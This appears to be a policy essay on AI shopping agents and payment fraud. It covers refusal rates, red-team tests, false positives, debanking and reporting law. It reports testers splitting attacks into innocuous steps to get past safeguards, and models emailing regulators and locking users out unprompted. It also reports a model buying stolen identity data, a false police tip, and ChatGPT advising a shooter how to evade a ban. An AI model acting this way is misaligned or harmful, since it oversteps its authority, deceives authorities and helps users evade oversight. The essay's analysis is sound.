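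However, better models can reduce the apparent conflict between safety and usefulness, some of which comes from models that cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with 99.0% of permitted ones. OpenAI similarly found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones.

Sonnet 5 also tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what the user wants something for before starting work. American lawyers have a similar duty to inquire. Asking first suits ambiguous purchases because an honest student can answer in a few seconds and still get her laptop, which a refusal would prevent.

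### When the user has an answer ready

A thief can also answer a question in a few seconds. To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The experts who read the results found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They also found it somewhat easier than Mythos 5 to sway with a story that made a harmful request seem legitimate.

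These conversations were about subjects such as extremism and influence operations, but the same weaknesses would help a thief who first asks an agent to use a stranger's card, then claims the card belongs to an aunt. Anthropic says the standing instructions on its website partly correct the problem.

Anthropic also runs an automated behavioral audit, which places its models in simulated situations and scores their conduct. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit uses roughly 2,000 scenarios. In the audit, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested by July 2026.

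Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announces that the newer model achieved the best audit scores so far. However, the same model refused malicious requests least often in the agent tests. The audit measures much more than whether a model complies with malicious requests, including whether it misleads its user. A model can therefore improve on most of the measures without getting better at refusing such requests, so legislators who want evidence about fraud would need the separate misuse score.

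A good audit of the card example must include claims of permission that the agent cannot verify. The simulated mother has agreed in some conversations and not in others, but the user says "she said it's fine" in all of them. Penalising the agent for believing the lie would be unfair because the words are identical, so the audit should vary the other evidence. In one version the user mentions finding the card on a train, and in another the user asks for a shop that skips the security code. An agent that still buys the laptop in either version has ignored evidence in the conversation.

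### Trying again

A refusal rate usually describes a single attempt, but most thieves can make several. If an agent refuses a share *r* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − rⁿ

A thief with five attempts would succeed at least once about 54% of the time against Mythos 5.1 (refusal rate 85.71%) and about 28% of the time against Opus 5 (93.75%).

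These estimates are probably too high for someone who keeps making the same request, because a model that refuses to test thirty cards will often refuse again when the wording changes. Still, in hCaptcha's test, agents complied after one or more retries in 15 cases. In prompt injection tests on Opus 5, the attacker succeeded 0.4% of the time with one attempt and 3.6% with ten, fairly close to the 3.9% the formula gives for ten.

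In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which covers jailbreaks generally.

The provider has an advantage over the model because it can count a user's failed attempts across conversations. Five refused requests to use other people's cards are much stronger evidence of fraud than one. OpenAI has begun to connect the model's protections with the provider's. It trained Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk, and a separate system called "safety context" combines warning signs from several conversations.

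OpenAI reports testing safety context on conversations about self-harm and violence. The same design could help with fraud, but it would also carry mistakes forward. If the company wrongly flagged a carer who used three neighbours' cards, her agent might treat all her other requests as more suspicious. She would need a way to find out about the flag and have it removed.

### Splitting the work

Some users never make a request that the agent would recognise as harmful. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to look for weaknesses, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on software with known flaws. Its testers sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible failures.

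Anthropic decided that its policy allowed one of these eleven attempts. In the other ten, the testers split the job into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of the ten attempts produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

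A thief could split a fraud between two providers' agents in much the same way. The result is still fairly encouraging for a duty meant to deter amateurs, since specialists needed many hours and a second model to get four working attacks. But payment fraud may be easier to divide, because buying a laptop takes much less skill than breaking into software and each step looks more ordinary.

Anthropic's report on this exercise covers what the model and its automatic filters let through, but not whether the company's investigators would have noticed the testers' accounts. Measuring that would be useful, because 6,500 requests aimed at a handful of targets form a pattern even when no single request looks wrong.

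### Why confirmation does not stop a thief

Purchase confirmations protect users against hijacked agents and mistakes. A thief wants the purchase and will simply approve it.

Protection for users has become very good. Gray Swan, a security testing company, tried prompt injection attacks on Fable 5.1 in 37 scenarios, some designed to trigger unintended payments. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 1.0% of the time. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of similar attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions.

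In these tests, a transaction is "unauthorised" if the user did not approve it, whereas banks use the word for transactions the cardholder did not approve. A thief's purchase with a stolen card can therefore count as authorised in the tests, although it is a crime. A provider could truthfully advertise that its agent never spends money without permission, even if the agent helps thieves use stolen cards.

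Confirmation has two modest effects on dishonest users. It slows down card testing, because someone who must approve thirty small purchases by hand loses much of the advantage of using an agent. It also leaves a record. If the screen showed the question "Is this your card?" when the names differed, an honest user could simply answer it, but a thief would have to lie, and the lie could later help an investigator or justify closing the account.

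To stop the first purchase, the request for approval has to reach the cardholder, which usually means going through her bank.

### What investigators have found

Anthropic's threat intelligence team looks for criminals and state-backed groups among the company's users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams, fraud and other misuse that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One scheme was a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud the people who joined.

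The report's most relevant case for payment fraud involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking member ran an online shop that sold stolen card records with the cardholders' personal details and showed buyers the victims' addresses on a map. Its web address imitated that of the French national police.

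The affiliates stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into. An access key lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to target other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to continue developing the card shop.

Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It also shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this was appropriate. The published account covers what the criminals did in much more detail than how the team noticed them.

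Refusing individual requests would probably have done little to stop the card shop. A website that sells stolen cards needs a database, a search function and a map, just as a website that sells houses does. A model could recognise the business if it read the card records or the shop's description, but a programmer can keep those out of the conversation. The code for a fake dating app may also be ordinary, because the fraud lies in what the owner does with the app.

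An identity check would not have helped much either. The key belonged to a victim, so a provider that had carefully verified its customer would have had the victim's name on file. To catch the fraud, the provider would have needed to notice a change in the customer's behavior. A company whose software normally answers support questions has little reason to start probing other firms' systems. This is one of the few situations in which an agent provider has a baseline of normal activity like a bank's, because a business often uses its key for the same job every day.

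Three weeks is also slow compared with payment fraud, in which a thief can test thirty cards in an hour and receive a laptop within days. Investigators who need weeks may break up an organised group, but they will not protect the first victims of a quick fraud. To protect those victims, the provider needs automatic limits, such as pausing payments after several different cards fail.

### How much the threat reports prove

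Anthropic says that it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. The cases show that account monitoring can find serious criminals, but not what share of them it finds, because nobody can list the cases the team missed.

The report also gives more attention to organised groups that build tools and attack companies. A person who uses an agent to buy a laptop with a stolen card would be a poor subject for a case study, even if thousands of people did the same. To judge how well a provider monitors ordinary payment fraud, a regulator would need to know how many accounts it closes for such fraud, how long after the first fraudulent payment it closes them, and how many users win an appeal.

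Anthropic's investigators offer some support for the concern that agents give criminals abilities they would otherwise lack. They argue in a report that AI has removed much of the gap in labour and tools between lone operators and well-funded groups. In one case, they say, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But the report also describes attack software that anyone can download, so a provider that closes an account may only send the criminal elsewhere.

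Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from an attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. For hacking, at least, it partly credits the models' stronger safeguards. Criminals may also have preferred cheaper models or escaped notice. The finding is encouraging but doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Where providers put their effort

Universal monitoring is already technically possible. OpenAI runs an automatic monitor on all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitor checks for misbehaviour by the model, such as breaking out of its limits. Checking for misbehaviour by users would require different rules and information from outside the conversation, particularly declined payments and chargebacks. It would also intrude more on privacy, because it would treat users as suspects.

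Providers have so far reserved their strictest controls for dangers other than fraud. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An organisation that needs fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent commentary on the November release, likewise writes that the versions differ mainly in those two fields.

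This arrangement is a private customer check that varies with the type of service. Most people use Fable without applying, and those who want riskier abilities have to show why they should have them.

A company can reasonably worry more about biological weapons than about stolen laptops, but the difference in effort also supports the argument that providers have too little reason of their own to stop payment fraud. A provider with a limited safety budget will probably spend it on dangers that could destroy its business.

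### What refusal catches and what monitoring catches

The tests and cases suggest a fairly clear division of work between the model and the provider.

| What the user does | What refusing a request can do | What monitoring the account can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes in thirty card numbers and asks which work | Stop the task at once | Notice the user trying again in other words |
| Tries thirty cards in thirty separate sessions | Very little, because each purchase looks normal | Count the cards and failed payments |
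| Uses a company's stolen access key | Stop openly criminal requests | Notice the change in how the customer uses the model |
| Buys tickets through twenty accounts that share an address | Stop it if the user admits the purpose | Connect the orders |
| Buys one laptop with a stolen card and a believable story | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

Refusal is fast and needs no record of the user's past, so it works even for a new customer and in an encrypted service. Developers can also test it before release, which makes it the easier duty to enforce. But it works only if the user reveals the crime in a form that the model can detect.

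Monitoring can find a crime that the user never mentions, but only after enough activity forms a pattern. It requires logs, staff and a way to correct mistakes. Each provider can also monitor only its own service, so someone who spreads thirty cards across agents from six providers may look like six customers with a few cards each.

A fraudster who buys a single laptop and tells a believable story can get past both the agent and its provider. Stricter refusals would mostly hurt legitimate buyers, such as a student using her mother's card, so the cardholder's bank is still better placed to stop this kind of fraud.

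## The cost of wrongly refusing honest users

A stricter agent turns away more thieves, but also more honest customers like the student with her mother's card. Because honest customers far outnumber thieves, wrongly refusing even a small share of them can produce more wrong refusals than right ones.

### The arithmetic of rare fraud

Suppose an agent handles 10 million tasks a day, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Suppose also that it refuses 1% of honest tasks and 93.75% of fraudulent ones, the rate at which Claude Opus 5 refused malicious computer tasks in Anthropic's test. Each day it would refuse 9,375 fraudulent tasks and 99,900 honest ones, so only about 9% of the tasks it refused would be fraudulent.

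The 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of honest tasks that the agent treats as fraud. If *p* is the share of tasks that are fraudulent, *d* the share of frauds that the agent refuses, and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

share of refusals that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Lowering *f* to 0.18% cuts the wrong refusals to about 18,000 a day, and about 34% of refusals are then right. The result also depends heavily on how common fraud is:

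| Share of tasks that are fraudulent | Refusals that are right if *f* is 1% | Refusals that are right if *f* is 0.18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 84% |
| 3.5 in 100 | 77% | 95% |

These inputs are illustrative. The last row uses a figure from Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for online merchants. They reported that 3.5% of orders were fraudulent, on average. The share of an agent's tasks that are fraudulent is probably lower, since many tasks, such as comparing laptops, involve no payment. An agent may also catch less fraud in practice than in a test, because some thieves tell a believable story. If it caught only half the fraud in the first example, about 5% of its refusals would be correct.

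A provider can therefore avoid refusing many honest users by focusing its checks where fraud is most common. A user who has tried four cards that all failed deserves a much closer look than one who asks to compare prices.

### Card payments declined by mistake

Shops and banks already turn away many honest customers. In the same survey, 65% of merchants estimated that they wrongly reject between 2% and 10% of orders, mostly towards the lower end. These figures are partly guesses, because a declined order leaves no dispute to show that the customer was honest, as Rolfe points out in *AI agents expose a costly blind spot in fraud prevention*. Shops may also mistake an honest user's agent for a malicious bot, so they could refuse a purchase that had passed the agent's check.

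Estimates of the cost vary widely. Datos Insights' *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026) puts false declines at $213 billion worldwide in 2025, while PYMNTS's *Payment Declines Hit Gen Z Harder Than Any Other Generation* cites an estimate of $50 billion in lost revenue. An older American study, covered in Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says*, found that about 15% of cardholders had at least one payment declined in a year because of unfounded suspicion. It put lost sales at $118 billion and card fraud at $9 billion.

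That comparison exaggerates the problem. The $9 billion is what thieves took despite the declined payments, and would have been higher without them. A declined payment also isn't always a lost sale, since many customers use another card.

### How banks dropped whole groups

A shop that declines an honest order loses a sale, but a bank may be better off without a customer if checking her costs more than she brings in. Dropping whole groups of customers for this reason is called de-risking.

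Companies that send money from the United States to Somalia lost bank accounts in 2015. According to *Understanding Debanking*, a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a regulator told one bank to close such accounts unless it could be reasonably sure that the money was legitimate. The bank closed them because the extra monitoring was not worth the cost. Banks near the Mexican border also closed branches and accounts when the rules required more intensive monitoring there.

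Charities have had similar trouble. AlgorithmWatch's *Can Algorithms Close My Bank Account?* recounts how Koffi Agodjro, a chaplain at the 2024 Paris Olympics, was in the Olympic Village when he discovered that a bank had closed his mosque's account without explanation. But a closure that looks like prejudice can have another cause. When Bank of America closed the accounts of a Christian charity working in Uganda, the charity's supporters blamed religious discrimination. One of the accounts turned out to serve a debt-collection agency that the bank had not known about.

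Migrants are the latest group to lose accounts. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that banks had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 American consumers in recent months. Experts thought the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies.

That same month, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued an advisory on workers without authorisation. According to NCLC's *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026), a brief by a consumer group that opposes the policy, the advisory treats a type of taxpayer number used by people without a Social Security number, including foreign students and the spouses of citizens, as a reason for closer checks. An agent provider that accepted only Social Security numbers as proof of identity would exclude the same people.

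### The backlash against debanking

Sudden account closures, or "debanking", have become a political issue in the United States and Britain. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to investigate closures based on customers' political or religious views. Examiners had also used the idea of "reputation risk" to question banks about customers who might attract bad publicity. A rule that took effect in June 2026 removed reputation risk from bank supervision, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026).

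In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reported on nine large banks after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes how PNC refused credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. The OCC could not determine how common such cases were. It accepted that anti-money-laundering rules can justify a refusal, but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then took action against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

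Political bias probably explains few account closures. The Cato Institute cites a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about closures, only 35 of which contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". But customers who never learn why a bank dropped them cannot complain about the reason, so the true number may be higher. The American measures also do little for customers whom a bank wrongly suspects of fraud.

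Britain's response is broader. Under contracts made since April 28, 2026, banks must normally give 90 days' notice before closing an account. They must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and tell her about any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) estimates that the rules will cost firms £76.1 million over ten years.

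The British rules have exceptions for cases where the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime or cannot complete its customer checks. These exceptions are understandable, but they leave honest people who look like criminals or whose documents don't match with the least protection.

### Who bears the errors

*Banking While Muslim* (Chouhoud, 2023) reports a 2022 American poll in which 27% of Muslims had experienced problems with banks or other financial companies, compared with 12% of the general public, 23% of Black Americans and 11% of white Americans. Among people who had problems, 24% of Muslims had heard that a keyword in their transaction was a red flag, compared with 4% of the general public.

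The poll relies on self-reports and cannot separate prejudice from differences in how people use their accounts. For example, 29% of the Muslims with problems had heard that international transactions were restricted, compared with 2% of the public. Muslims born in the United States reported problems almost three times as often as those born abroad, which suggests foreign birth is not the main explanation.

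The Netherlands Court of Audit examined banks' reports of unusual transactions and found that 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, far more than their share of the population would suggest (*Anti-money laundering checks*, 2026). The auditors could not explain the difference and did not assume that it was discrimination.

A rule that never mentions ethnicity can still lead banks to check some ethnic groups more often. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks* reports that the head of the Dutch banking association told a newspaper that banks must investigate transactions involving countries on high-risk lists. Turkey is on those lists, so a customer who sends money to her parents there is more likely to get a call from her bank. DutchNews' *ING carried out extra checks on clients with foreign names* (2024) reports a more direct case, in which the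 Dutch human rights body found that ING had ordered extra checks on two clients because of their foreign surnames.

These studies concern banks, but they suggest which honest users an agent could wrongly suspect. They might be carers, families who share cards, people who have changed their names, or people whose Arabic or Russian names are spelled differently in English on each document. A small trader's order of thirty pairs of trainers for a market stall also looks much like a reseller's.

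Disabled users may be unable to do a task themselves when an agent wrongly refuses it, as when a blind user cannot use a shop's website to place an order. Users who depend on an agent in this way also give it more tasks than occasional users do, so they have more chances of being wrongly refused. If an agent wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate tasks and the errors are independent, someone who gives it 200 such tasks a year has about an 87% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

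False positives won't fall at random, because a carer's cards will look odd every week. An average rate of 1% could mean that 95% of users never have a problem, while the other 5% have one in every five tasks. Providers should therefore measure false positives by group as well as overall. For example, they could send an agent pairs of requests that differ only in the cardholder's name and check whether it asks more questions about one than the other.

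### When refusal is still worthwhile

An agent may not be too strict even if most of its refusals are wrong, because fraud can cost its victims far more than a refusal costs an honest user. In the first example, the agent refuses about 11 honest tasks for every fraud it stops. If each fraud would have cost its victims $1,500, the refusals prevent more loss than they cause as long as a wrong one costs the honest user less than about $140 on average.

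Most wrong refusals probably do much less harm than that. The student can order the laptop herself on the shop's website in a few minutes. The losses from serving thieves are large, too. Banks charged $34 billion in disputed card payments back to merchants in 2025, according to *Chargebacks* (Apgar, 2026), a report sponsored by Mastercard, although many disputes don't involve a thief. A few stolen laptops can wipe out a small shop's profit for the month.

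But a thief can also finish the purchase by hand, which weakens this argument. If only one in ten thieves gives up after a refusal, refusing a fraud prevents an average loss of $150, and the break-even cost of a wrong refusal falls from $140 to $14. For a $30 phone case, it is about 28 cents. Refusal does the most good where the agent gives the thief a real advantage, as in testing thirty cards, and where honest users lose almost nothing.

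The argument also fails for the blind user, who cannot simply do the job herself. A provider might offer her a phone line where an employee can check the order and approve it.

### Matching the response to the suspicion

An agent provider has other options besides serving a user and refusing her.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A few seconds | Has to lie |
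| Delay until the cardholder confirms | Minutes or hours, and perhaps a sold-out concert | Fails without the cardholder's help |
| Spending limit | Has to make large purchases another way | Can steal less through the agent |
| Refusal | Has to do the task by hand or go without | Has to find another route |
| Ban | Loses the service, and perhaps files and bookings | Has to open a new account |

A provider can reasonably act on weak suspicion if the response barely inconveniences honest users, but it needs strong evidence to ban someone. If the provider in the first example banned everyone whose task it refused, up to 99,900 honest people a day would lose their accounts. Answering a question instead would take most of them only a few seconds.

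A second check can also make the final refusals much more accurate. Suppose the provider asks the cardholder's bank about each of the 109,275 tasks it would have refused, and this check has the same error rates as the first. The provider would then refuse 8,789 frauds and 999 honest tasks, so about 90% of its refusals would be right. Only 586 more frauds would get through than with one check. This works only if the second check uses new information. The same model, asked to reconsider the same conversation, would probably repeat many of its mistakes.

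Merchants' experience gives some support for checking orders before refusing them. In the Visa Acceptance Solutions survey, merchants manually screened an average of 21% of their orders and declined only 18% of those. Some of the orders they accepted were probably fraudulent, but automatically refusing every screened order would have turned away many honest customers.

Bans do the most damage when companies share them. British banks can record a suspected fraudster in a database run by Cifas, an industry body whose members also include lenders, insurers and phone companies. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the consumer group Which?, found that an entry lasts six years and can stop someone from getting a bank account, a mortgage or a phone contract. The bank doesn't have to tell the customer about the entry.

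The ombudsman upheld about 31% of complaints that mentioned Cifas. Cifas replied that successful complaints were very few compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. Both figures are hard to interpret because people who complain are more likely than most to have a good case, and people who don't know about an entry can't complain. A shared list of banned agent users would stop a thief from moving to another provider, but if one company listed the carer by mistake, the other providers would refuse the carer too.

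### Reasons and appeal

An honest user often has evidence that would clear her, such as a marriage certificate or her mother's phone number, but she can offer it only if she knows what the provider doubts. Many bank customers never learn what their bank doubted. Hundreds of complaints in the US Senate Banking Committee's *Debanking complaints analysis* mention a lack of communication or explanation, and others say the customer had no clear way to appeal.

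Banks may not explain why they closed an account, partly because they are banned from tipping off customers about suspicious activity reports. If a bank closed an account because it had filed several reports, a full explanation could reveal them, so its staff are safest saying nothing. A customer whose account was closed by mistake then cannot correct the error, and an appeal is of little use if she cannot see or answer the evidence against her.

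Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that explanations should be mandatory as long as they don't disclose a report. The Cato Institute goes further and wants Congress to repeal the secrecy rules. Repeal would let customers defend themselves, but it would also warn real money launderers, who could then move their money before investigators arrived.

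An agent provider that files no reports has no such secret to protect. It can tell the student that the name on the card differs from hers and that her mother can approve the payment in her banking app. It should keep some details private, such as the number of cards that triggers a review, because a thief who knew it would stay just below it.

An appeal must also be able to undo the harm. Lipson found that British customers who win a complaint about a closed account usually receive an apology and compensation, but very rarely get the account back. An agent provider could restore a wrongly closed account, and could hear the user before banning them unless a fraud was under way. An appeal over a wrongly refused concert ticket would have to be decided within minutes.

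## Reporting users and the risk of surveillance

If an agent wrongly refuses to serve an honest user, she can usually finish the purchase by hand. But if she is wrongly reported to the police, she may not find out until an officer contacts her, and the report can stay on file long after she has explained herself. The agent might decide to report her itself, for example by emailing the authorities in the middle of a task, or the provider's staff might decide to call the police. The law could also require providers to report users, as it requires banks to report customers.

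### When an agent contacts the authorities itself

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company, with instructions to act boldly in service of its values. While answering a simple question, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from the regulator. Before the simulated user could intervene, it emailed the Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, and copied the Securities and Exchange Commission and the news organisation ProPublica.

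Opus 4 frequently reported users when their wrongdoing was egregious, it had access to a command line, and its instructions encouraged initiative. Sometimes it also locked users out of their systems. Anthropic thought such reports might be appropriate in principle, but warned that they could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

The model's behavior depended heavily on its instructions. Early versions of the same model, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, placed orders for stolen identity information, a problem Anthropic says it largely fixed before release. A model is a poor judge of when to call the police if its instructions can lead it either to expose fraud or to commit it.

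Other testers have produced similar behaviour. Willison, a programmer, tried a test called SnitchBench and got a model to draft a report on 12 concealed deaths in a fictional drug trial. *Why did my model do that* describes a test in which a model had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar and found a file showing that the main client used the company's product to surveil and target the population. The model sometimes added its concerns to the email, sometimes refused the task, and sometimes polished the email as instructed, and users could not predict which it would do.

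Models have also reported things that were not wrong. When Anthropic released Petri, an automated auditing tool, in October 2025, it noted that some models tried to expose companies for acts that were plainly harmless in the test scenario, such as putting sugar in sweets. In its audits of later models, Anthropic scores unrequested whistleblowing separately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks the model to practically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough.

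*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes the opposite case for agents that work inside AI companies. It argues that these agents will have access to evidence of misconduct in files and messages, and that developers have never tried to train models to report well, for instance by matching the strength of a report to the evidence. The point about access may be true of a company's internal agents, which can read thousands of documents, but a shopping agent usually has only one conversation and a few web pages.

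Letting an agent report users would also give attackers a new way to cause harm. Someone could plant text on a web page that makes an honest user look like a thief, much as attackers now plant instructions to steal passwords. The agent would then send the police a false accusation in the user's name or its provider's.

### The invented police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model falsely wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

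Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in and sending forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, a delay that the department called "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classifies the tip as a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted, and describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal. The report does not give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, as *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations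 until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

The false tip described in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) is weak evidence about whistleblowing, because the model was not trying to expose anyone, but it is better evidence about public tip lines. According to the article, the department set up the site to gather tips about unsolved homicides. Forms like this have to accept messages from strangers, and an agent can submit tips faster than detectives can check them. If the law ever requires reports about agent users, a named company should submit each one through an authenticated channel, with a person responsible for it.

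### How providers decide when to call the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user who may be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

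A mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 exposed the limits of that threshold. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the Canadian police but decided the chats did not show credible or imminent planning. After the shooting, OpenAI found that the attacker had opened a second account.

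Journalists later obtained some of the chats. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. In *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, Follman (2026) quotes one piece of the chatbot's advice: "Just be clever about it." The provider's ban was weak because it did not alert anyone outside the company and because the company's own product helped the attacker get around it.

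OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible and would set up a direct contact with Canadian police. It said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The suit, filed in California, also alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

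British Columbia's attorney general also asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). The federal government said the published chats raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026). The Canadian Press (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, that the company is contesting a demand from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the attack.

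OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether to call the police without the benefit of hindsight. Many users have violent chats, but very few of them will ever attack anyone. Under a lower threshold for reporting, police would visit more of the harmless ones. Those errors are much easier to justify when lives are at risk than when a thief might get a $1,500 laptop. OpenAI's 2025 threshold would not have covered payment fraud.

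American law draws a similar line. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store people's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the government. It has exceptions for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and for evidence of a crime that the company comes across inadvertently. How far the act applies to AI agents is unsettled. If it applies, a provider that searched its logs for card fraud and reported what it found would fit neither exception well, though it could use its terms of service to ask users to consent to disclosure.

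### Bank reports and the Fourth Amendment

A law that compels reports raises a question under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The Supreme Court rejected such challenges to banks' duties in two cases.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the US Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act against a challenge by banks, customers and civil-liberties advocates. It held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to get them, and that the government could require banks to report large cash transactions. But Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, wrote separately that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. They warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise "substantial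 and difficult constitutional questions".

Two years later, the court decided *United States v. Miller*. Treasury agents suspected Miller of making untaxed whiskey and had subpoenaed his banks for cheques and deposit slips. The court held that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in these papers because they were the banks' business records, and he had willingly shared the information in them. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, is the main reason suspicious activity reports need no warrant.

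*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the doctrine. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The court held, by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant for such records. It reasoned that the records gave a nearly complete account of where the suspect had been, and that he had not really chosen to share them, because a phone produces them automatically and modern life is difficult without a phone. The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and did not overturn *Miller*.

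A court might protect the user's conversation in an agent's log under *Carpenter* but leave the bare record of a payment unprotected under *Miller*. The government could argue that a user who types an instruction shares it with the provider more deliberately than a phone owner shares a location. The user could reply that emails also pass through a company, yet the Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the police need a warrant to read them. The reply seems stronger than the government's argument for the conversation, but weaker for the payment record.

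### Reporting without a duty to search

The law on child sexual abuse material avoids some of these problems. Under federal law, an online platform that learns of apparent abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law expressly does not require platforms to monitor users or search for the material. Many large platforms search anyway, usually by comparing a hash of each image with hashes of known abuse images.

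The Fourth Amendment explains much of this arrangement. It restricts the government but not a private company that searches its own service for its own reasons. If Congress ordered the search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to drug tests that federal rules authorised but did not require private railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The court upheld those tests as reasonable, but a search of everyone's messages without a warrant would be much harder to defend. If a court found such a search unconstitutional, it could exclude the resulting evidence, which could make offenders harder to convict.

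*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) showed that the problem can extend to the organization that receives a company's reports. AOL's filter matched one image attached to an email and stopped the message. AOL forwarded it to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or at least acted as the government's agent. Congress had given it duties and powers that no ordinary private body had. The court also held that NCMEC had carried out a new search by opening more than AOL had examined.

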